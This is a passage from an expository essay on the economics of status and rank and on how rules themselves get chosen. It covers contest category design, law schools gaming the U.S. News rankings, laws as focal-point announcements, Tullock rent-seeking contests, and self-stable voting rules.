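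These results depend on people caring about their order and not the distances between them. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins (2021) studies people who compare how much they spend with how much others spend. If they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, greater inequality can reduce welfare at every income level. In the rank model, each person's spending depends only on the incomes below their own, but Hopkins cites evidence that spending by the rich affects what others spend. According to Hopkins, perhaps only one study has directly tested the two kinds of comparison, and a mixture of rank and distance fitted its data best.

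Competition is also not always wasteful. Truyts points out that if people compete for a spouse by saving, the spouse shares the savings. Without competition, people might save too little because they would ignore the benefit to their future spouse.

### How categories change effort

An employer or a teacher can divide people into ranks in different ways. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) models a designer who announces a set of categories, after which n contestants choose how hard to work. Each contestant knows their own ability, a, but not the others', and effort e lowers their payoff by e/a. The designer fills the categories in order of effort. The value of a category to each member is the number of people in lower categories minus the number in higher ones, so these values add up to zero across all contestants.

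Their effects on effort do not cancel out. The table below applies the paper's formula for total expected effort to four contestants under two distributions of ability. In one, abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, talent is rare, and half of all people have an ability below about 0.03.

| Size of categories, top first | Value of each place | Effort, abilities evenly spread | Effort, talent rare |
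|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| 1, 3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3, 1, −2, −2 | 3.6 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 4.0 | 0.57 |

When abilities are evenly spread, people make the most effort if each person gets a separate rank. When talent is rare, singling out one winner and ranking everyone else equally produces more effort. Many people of modest ability then have a reasonable chance of coming first, and the rare talented person needs a large reward to make an effort because they face little competition.

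Moldovanu and colleagues prove that the best set of categories has one person at the top, whatever the distribution of ability. Splitting a top category of two lowers the reward for coming second, but the stronger contestant's extra effort more than makes up for this. They also prove that a separate place for each person is best if ability has an increasing failure rate, which means that the higher the level of ability, the larger the proportion of people at or above it who are only just at it. Even then, the best division into two categories produces at least half the maximum effort, and 80% in the table. An organisation that finds detailed rankings expensive may therefore lose little by using two grades.

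Coarse grades play a larger role in *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos 2010), where students care about their rank in class and their scores depend partly on chance. Leaving chance aside, suppose a strong student scores 90 with work and 80 without, while a weak student scores at most 60. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the teacher gives an A for 85 or more and a B for anything lower, the strong student gets the same grade as the weak one unless they work.

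Dubey and Geanakoplos find that when abilities differ widely, the best grading scheme based on fixed score thresholds always uses coarse grades, and that the teacher should give fewer As than there are top students. They also find that fixed thresholds motivate students better than grading on a curve, which awards a set share of each grade, if students' scores are independent. Moldovanu and colleagues often find that the finest ranking is best. Both results can be right because Moldovanu and colleagues studied only categories based on the order of performance and sought the largest total effort, whereas Dubey and Geanakoplos wanted every student to work hard.

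### Whether people want rank for itself

The models above put rank directly into the utility function, as Robert Frank did in 1985 and Arthur Robson did in 1992 with rank in wealth. This resembles putting money in the utility function, and economists have objected to both on similar grounds.

In an alternative model that Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite published in 1992, nobody cares about rank as such. Each man inherits wealth, consumes some of it and leaves the rest to his son, whose welfare he cares about. Richer sons marry richer women, so a son's marriage depends on how his wealth compares with that of other sons. Fathers therefore save at least as much as they would if wealth did not affect marriage, and usually more. An observer who saw only the saving might conclude that the fathers wanted a high rank in wealth for its own sake.

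The same people can behave differently under another social rule. Cole and colleagues describe an "aristocratic" arrangement in which a son inherits his father's status if he marries a woman of the same standing, but loses it if he marries a richer woman from a lower family. Families then have less reason to save for a better match. The arrangement can fail because families near the bottom have little status to lose, and it lasts only if wealth was unequal enough at the start.

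Postlewaite, in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, argues for deriving the concern for rank from how people allocate things such as marriage partners and jobs. If economists can add rank to a utility function whenever they like, they can explain almost any behaviour and so predict very little. A model that starts from marriage or jobs can predict how the concern for rank will change when the allocation changes. For example, Truyts describes work by Giacomo Corneo and Olivier Jeanne showing that competition for spouses may reduce saving if people marry young, because they then need to spend visibly early in life.

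Postlewaite accepts that people may have an inborn desire for status, and suggests that it evolved through competition for mates. Truyts adds that such a desire may not always serve its original purpose, so a model in which people pursue rank only for its rewards could mispredict what they do. For example, someone may keep trying to outdo a neighbour long after either could gain from it.

Truyts reports the best-known survey, which Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998. For each of 12 goods or characteristics, respondents chose between having more than others and having more in absolute terms but less than others. In the question on income, they could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. For some items, up to 80% preferred to be ahead of others. The share was highest for attractiveness and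 intelligence, in the middle for income, and lowest for workload and vacation time, where it was still almost 20%.

The survey cannot show whether respondents wanted rank for its own sake. People compete for partners through their looks and for jobs through their intelligence, but a colleague's longer holiday rarely hurts anyone's chances of getting a partner or a job. We would therefore expect this pattern of answers if people wanted rank for its rewards. Holding prices fixed does not rule out those rewards, because people also compete for things that money alone does not allocate.

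The answers also depend on what researchers ask. In a 1991 survey by Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin, respondents compared a job paying $35,000, where colleagues earned $38,000, with one paying $33,000, where colleagues earned $30,000. When asked to choose, 85% picked the better-paid job, but 64% of a separate group thought they would be happier in the other. Many people apparently expect rank to affect their happiness but still choose the higher salary.

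Studies of real lives don't rely on hypothetical answers. Matthew Rablen and Andrew Oswald (2008) compared 524 scientists who had either won a Nobel Prize or been nominated without winning. After correcting for several possible biases, they found that winning lengthened life by one to two years on average. Nominees are a good comparison group because they were also at the top of their fields. But a Nobel Prize also brings money, invitations and influence, so the study cannot isolate the effect of status.

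Experiments on vervet monkeys changed rank more directly. The dominant male has on average about 50% more serotonin, a chemical linked to mood, in his blood than other males. When researchers removed him, serotonin rose in the monkey that replaced him and fell again when the old leader returned. This supports the idea that animals have a built-in response to rank. But a dominant monkey also gets privileges, and a chemical response does not show what a person would give up for a higher rank.

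A more direct test would remove the rewards. Researchers could let people work for a higher rank that no one else would learn about and that affected nothing else. Someone who wanted rank purely for its rewards would refuse to do the work. Researchers could also keep a public ranking but allocate jobs or places by lottery. People who wanted rank only to get those jobs or places would stop competing once they understood the change. They might continue out of habit at first, so the experiment would have to last long enough for habits to fade.

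An audience affects how much people give to charity. Some institutions list donors by the range their gift falls in, such as $501 to $1,000. Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad found that the average gift in each range was very close to the minimum. William Harbaugh estimated from data on law school alumni's gifts that donations would fall if schools published nothing and rise if they published exact amounts. These donors evidently cared what others would see, but they might have wanted admiration, business contacts or both.

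### Law schools and their rankings

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools changed their behaviour in response to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine's formula combined reputation surveys with measures such as students' admission test scores, spending and graduates' employment.

Schools could raise their median test score by offering scholarships to applicants with high scores. They could also raise it without admitting abler students, by changing which students counted. The magazine used only the scores of full-time first-year students, so some schools admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes or took them as second-year transfers. Some also gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which improved the employment figure. In 2009 the magazine began to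 include part-time students' scores, which removed the benefit of moving students between programmes.

In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data to the magazine, and many other law schools followed. Yale's dean objected that the formula treated graduates on public-interest fellowships funded by their school almost as if they were unemployed. The magazine kept ranking the schools using public information, so withholding data did not remove them from the comparison group. The schools had more success in changing the formula, which in the next ranking gave full credit for these fellowships, more weight to employment and bar exam results, and less weight to admission scores and reputation.

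## When the rules themselves can be chosen

The law schools that withheld their data treated the ranking formula as something they could influence, and the magazine did change it. For an agent in that position, the rules r are among the options. The agent can ask which rules to work for and how much to spend on getting them, as well as how to do well under the present rules. The agent also needs to know what counts as a change in the rules, because a new law sometimes makes no difference to what anyone does.

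### Rules on paper and rules in use

On many American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers go as fast as 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest how this can be an equilibrium. The police fine everyone clearly over 75 and some drivers at about 75, but nobody between 65 and 70, because they would gain little by stopping someone at 67. Drivers then have a reason to stay below 75 but no reason to slow down to 65. Someone who watched the traffic without reading the signs would conclude that the limit was about 75. In May 2010, ten French ministers proposed repealing a law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Repeal would have changed nothing, because everyone had forgotten the law.

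A rule can also influence people without getting them to comply. Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, measures a rule's strength by dividing the weight people give it by the weight it would need to change their behaviour. If cheating in an exam is worth 20 to a student and honesty is worth 10, an honour code must add slightly more than 10 in favour of honesty, through conscience or fear of punishment. If students give the code itself a weight of 2 and the punishment a weight of 4, the code's strength is about 6/10 = 0.6, and they cheat. At another university, where the punishment has the same weight but the code has a weight of 8, its strength is about 12/10 = 1.2, and they don't cheat. Introducing the first code would change how students feel about cheating without reducing the number who cheat.

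When people mainly want to do what others do, Hindriks instead measures the strength of a practice by dividing the share of people they expect to conform by the share at which they would switch. In the earlier model of money, sellers should accept notes if others accept them more than 15% of the time. If everyone accepts notes, the strength of the practice is 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7. This may help explain how a currency can outlast its government.

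### Laws as announcements

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, argue that even a law everyone obeys changes less than it seems to. They imagine a single "Game of Life" in which the players are all present and future people, and the moves are everything they could physically do. A law against theft leaves thieves just as able to take things and jailers just as able to lock doors. If people care only about physical outcomes, and the law gives them no new information, the game has the same equilibria with or without the law. Passing the law is then cheap talk, a message that does not itself alter anyone's payoffs. It can change behaviour only by changing what people expect of one another, which may move them from one equilibrium to another.

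Suppose that citizens, judges and jailers all behaved as if a law required everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. Nobody could gain by acting differently, even if no such law existed. Similarly, people in California went on applying Mexican law for a long time after the United States took it from Mexico. Conversely, Connecticut had a law against contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and the police did not intervene.

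In *The republic of beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu answers the objection that fines change drivers' payoffs by arguing that the officials who enforce a law are also players with their own interests. He illustrates this with two citizens in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking a rule whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep it than if both break it. A fine of 2 would give each a reason to keep the rule, but somebody has to impose it, so Basu adds an official as a third player. The table lists the payoffs to the first citizen, the second citizen and the official, in that order.

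| Citizens' choices | Official ignores violations | Official fines violators |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the first keeps it | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Only the second keeps it | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both break the rule | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, both citizens break the rule and the official ignores them; in the other, both keep it and the official is ready to fine them. A new law would not change any number in the table, but it might lead all three people to expect the second equilibrium.

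With these numbers, the second pattern depends on the official deciding before seeing what the citizens do. An official who saw a violation would get 1 by imposing the fine and 2 by ignoring it, so a citizen who foresaw this would break the rule and get 8 instead of 7. To make the threat credible, someone must be ready to punish lenient officials, and someone else must be ready to punish whoever fails to do that. In the tax example, Mailath and colleagues assume that judges and jailers who failed to do their part would face a reprimand, dismissal or jail. Hadfield and Weingast study punishment by ordinary people, such as refusing to cooperate with an offender. Such punishment also has to be an equilibrium, and people need a shared way to tell what deserves it.

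*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, by McAdams and Nadler, examines whether announcements can select an equilibrium. Participants played a hawk-dove game, like the earlier game about land, in which both players do badly if neither gives way. A message pointing to one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a random device had chosen the message. This is good evidence that a message that doesn't affect the payoffs can coordinate two people with conflicting interests, but weaker evidence about a legal system, where many officials must also respond to the message.

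Mailath and colleagues allow an exception for laws that affect utility directly, for example by making thieves feel guilty. The rule-in-force reading can create another. If someone wants a high legal balance for its own sake, a statute that multiplies all balances by ten benefits them even if every bank and shop ignores it. A statute that everyone ignored would have no value on the derived reading, or to someone on the rule-in-force reading who took "the rules in force" to mean the rules that people actually follow.

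Moving people to a new equilibrium requires an announcement that they will act on. Mailath and colleagues call the ability to make such an announcement authority. In their example, John proposes an Italian restaurant to a group of friends, and they all go because each expects the others to be there. John has authority over where they meet, but perhaps not over where any of them would eat alone. Authority over a constitution may likewise differ from the formal procedure for amending it. The paper cites Bruce Ackerman's view that Americans have changed their constitutional order three times in ways that broke the established procedure, beginning with the adoption of the Constitution. A leader may also have to choose between the best rule and one that people are more likely to follow. *Sources of authority*, by Morris, Mailath and Postlewaite, examines this trade-off.

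### What a fight over a rule costs

Suppose that two rivals want different rules and that whoever gets their way gains 100. Both can spend money on lawyers, advertising or lobbying. In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, explains, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain

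100 × x/(x + y) − x.

Spending one more unit raises the expected prize by about 100y/(x + y)². The rival should keep spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Since the two are in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which x = y. The condition then becomes 100/(4x) = 1, so x = 25. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and expects to gain 25 after subtracting what they spend. Spending either 16 or 36 against the other's 25 would reduce the expected gain to about 23.

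The two rivals together spend 50, half the prize. If they had tossed a coin instead, each would have expected to gain 50. With n equal rivals, total spending is 100(n − 1)/n, so ten of them would spend 90. The waste is smaller when spending has less influence on the result. If each rival's chance depended on the square root of their spending, two rivals would spend 12.5 each. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the theory predicts.

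The value of the prize to each rival depends on how that rival reads its own preference. Suppose two clubs disagree about a scoring formula that will decide which of them takes the last play-off place, worth 100 to either. On the derived reading, both compete for 100. Now suppose the league has already chosen the play-off teams, so the formula affects only the published table. Clubs on the derived reading would spend nothing. Clubs on the rule-in-force reading might still value the higher place at 100 and spend 25 each, even though winning would bring them nothing else. Clubs on the fixed-rule reading would spend nothing in either case, because they count places only by the old formula.

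Rivals with different readings may also value the same rule differently. If their valuations are V₁ and V₂, the first wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). Suppose one club values the higher place at 100 for its own sake, while the other values it at 25 for the ticket sales it brings. The first spends 16, the second spends 4, and the first wins with probability 0.8. Its expected gain, after subtracting what it spends, is 64, compared with 50 from a coin toss. Such contests can favour people who care about the official count over people who want only its benefits.

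People often fight over rules in groups, and each member may leave the effort to the others. Suppose that 40 people want one rule and 10 want another, that everyone on the winning side gets the full benefit, and that the burden on each person rises with the square of their effort. A formula in Corchón's survey then implies that each member of the larger group makes half as much effort as each member of the smaller one, but the larger group makes twice as much effort in total and wins two-thirds of the time. If the winners instead had to share a fixed prize, such as a piece of land, the two groups would make equal total efforts.

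### Choosing before knowing who will gain

The rivals would both prefer a coin toss to a contest, but a rule that avoided the fight would be easier to agree on before they knew which side they would be on. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by considering people who choose a voting rule without knowing which later votes they will win. Requiring few votes makes it easy for others to pass measures that harm them, but requiring many means that decisions take more time and bargaining.

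Suppose k is the share of votes required, the expected cost of other people's decisions is 100(1 − k)², and the cost of reaching decisions is 50k². The total is 37.5 when k is one half and 50 when everyone must agree. It is lowest, at about 33.3, when k is two-thirds. People who knew nothing about their future position would all face the same costs, so they could all accept a two-thirds rule.

Ignorance helps less when people care only about rank. A club that is equally likely to finish in any place has the same prospects under every scoring formula, because every formula produces the same set of places. The clubs could agree on a formula because it was cheaper to administer or made matches more exciting, but wanting a high place would give them no reason to prefer one formula to another.

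People also usually know something about their future position, and they need a procedure for choosing the rule. Barberà and Jackson (2004) note in *Choosing How to Choose* that Buchanan and Tullock raised the question of how people choose the rule for choosing rules, but avoided it by focusing on unanimous consent.

### Voting rules that survive their own use

Barberà and Jackson ask which voting rules would last if people could use them to replace themselves. In their model, n voters will later decide between keeping things as they are and making a change. A voting rule is a number s, the number of votes needed for the change to pass. Voters do not yet know which side they will take, but voter i knows the probability pᵢ that they will want the change. They get 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses, so the expected utility of rule s is

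Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others want the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others want it).

A rule s is self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than s voters prefer that rule to s. In Barberà and Jackson's example with five voters, voters 1, 2 and 3 each want the change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. Their formula gives the following utilities.

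| Votes needed | Voters 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 |

No rule here is self-stable. Under rule 3, the first three voters have enough votes to adopt rule 2, which they slightly prefer. Under rule 2, voters 4 and 5 can bring back rule 3. Four voters would replace rule 4 with rule 3, all five would replace rule 5 with rule 4, and any single voter could replace rule 1.

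Other groups have one self-stable rule or several. If an odd number of voters all have the same pᵢ, only simple majority rule is self-stable, even if every voter is very conservative. When the group splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win. In another of the paper's examples, five voters almost never want change and eleven almost always do. The self-stable rules then require 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes out of 16. The rule requiring 6 is self-stable because only the five conservative voters want to raise the threshold, and changing the rule takes six votes.

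Many constitutions require more votes to change the voting rule than to make ordinary decisions. The five voters could decide ordinary questions by three votes and require four to change that rule. At most three of them prefer any single alternative to it, so the arrangement would last. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing it, is stable in every society their model covers. California had the reverse arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Voters lowered it to 55% that year with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under the old requirement or the new one.

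A stricter test requires a rule to choose itself when people use it to choose among rules. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* describes a rule as inconsistent if it fails this test, because it rejects itself by its own standard. But Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, if people's preferences can vary widely enough, only dictatorial rules pass. Failing the test is therefore a weak reason to give up a rule, unless people are willing to accept a dictator.

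In Barberà and Jackson's model, once voters know which side they are on, voting on the rule first cannot change the result. If enough people want the change to pass it under the existing requirement s, they don't need a lower one, and if too few want it, they also lack the votes to lower the requirement. For the same reason, when clubs know the current table, voting on a scoring formula is close to voting on the places themselves.

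### Refusing a change because of what would follow

Self-stability compares each rule with its immediate replacement, but a new rule may also put different people in charge of the next change. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin give the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give power to the middle class, who would then introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least.

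Suppose the elite gets 5 a year under absolute monarchy, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 3 under democracy, and values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Reform brings one year of constitutional monarchy and then democracy, which is worth 8 + 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 35, so the elite refuses. It would accept reform only if it valued each year at less than 0.6 times the year before.

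The middle class might also prefer constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy. Both groups would then be better off if the middle class could commit to keeping constitutional monarchy, but nothing would bind it to that commitment once it had power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude that a rule is unstable when an alternative has enough support and would itself last. An attractive alternative does not threaten the existing rule if it would soon give way to something worse.

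The same reasoning changes the result for the five voters if they are patient and reject changes that would not last. The first three voters should no longer replace rule 3 with rule 2, because voters 4 and 5 would reverse the change. Voter 5 slightly prefers rule 4 to rule 5 but should veto the move, because the other four could then adopt rule 3. Rules 3 and 5 therefore stay in place, although neither is self-stable. This result extends the paper's idea but is not covered by its main theorems, which exclude cycles like the one between rules 2 and 3.

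How an agent counts a quantity affects which later changes they fear. Suppose that landowners could gain a reliable land register by giving their tenants a vote, and that the tenants would then open the land to everyone's animals. Owners whose preferences fit the derived reading might refuse the register to prevent the grazing. Owners who wanted only hectares in their own names wouldn't have this reason to refuse, because they would keep their titles after both reforms.

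### When the choice of rule is circular

People may choose a rule for the sake of a quantity that the rule itself defines, and that quantity can also determine who gets to choose. Barberà and Jackson compare this problem to the chicken and the egg, and note that economists usually look for an equilibrium or fixed point. Here, that would be a rule that leads people to choose the same rule again.

The three schools from the earlier ranking example show how the number of solutions can vary. Suppose the weight on exam results can be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, and each school wants to rank as high as possible under whichever weight applies. School A comes first at 0.7, B at 0.5 and C at 0.4. C comes last at 0.7 and A at 0.4, while A and C tie for last at 0.5.

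| Who chooses the next weight | Weights that would last |
|---|---|
| A majority of the three schools | 0.5 |
| The school in first place | 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 |
| The school in last place | None |

Under majority voting, B and C would replace a weight of 0.7 with 0.5, and A and B would replace 0.4 with 0.5. If the school in first place chooses, it keeps the weight that put it there. If the school in last place chooses, C replaces 0.7 with 0.4, then A replaces 0.4 with 0.7, and the cycle repeats. At 0.5, either of the two tied schools would also want a different weight.

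The circle depends on the rule-in-force reading. If the schools judged their places by the weight of 0.7 whatever weight the magazine used, no change of weight could improve any school's place, so the schools would have no reason to make one. On the derived reading, the circle remains if applicants follow the published ranking and disappears if they ignore it.

Let g(w) be the weight people would choose next if the present weight were w. A weight lasts if g(w) = w. When the weight can take any value from 0 to 1, a lasting weight exists if g has no jumps. This is because g(w) cannot be below w at w = 0 or above it at w = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. There is exactly one lasting weight if a change in w always changes g(w) by no more than some fixed fraction of that change, such as half. For example, if g(w) = 0.2 + 0.5w, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.55, then 0.475, and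 approaches 0.4. If g rises more steeply in places, there can be several lasting weights. When the school in last place chooses, g jumps from a high weight to a low one at w = 0.5, so there may be no lasting weight.

When there are several solutions, Barberà and Jackson do not say which one people will reach. An agent could compare them by something that does not depend on the rules, such as the goods each person would have. This works well if everyone ranks them in the same order. In Basu's game, both citizens prefer the equilibrium in which they keep the rule (7 each instead of 2), but the official prefers the other (2 instead of 1). If each citizen could reliably promise to give the official 1 for moving to the equilibrium the citizens prefer, the payoffs there would be 6, 6 and 3, and all three would prefer it. The schools have a harder problem, because only one can come first and they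 may have nothing to offer each other. They could draw lots, or let someone outside the ranking choose, such as a group of applicants who want the weight that best predicts how much they will learn.

An agent also has to consider which rule other people expect. Suppose everyone gets 2 if they all keep an old rule and 3 if they all adopt a new one, and anyone who follows a different rule from the others gets 0. If q is the probability that the others will adopt the new rule, adopting it is worth 3q and keeping the old one is worth 2(1 − q), so the agent should switch only if q is above 0.4. People know that others have followed the old rule before, which tends to lower q, but a public announcement can raise q for everyone at once. When Sweden changed to driving on the right, everyone knew the date in advance, so no driver had to guess when the others would switch.
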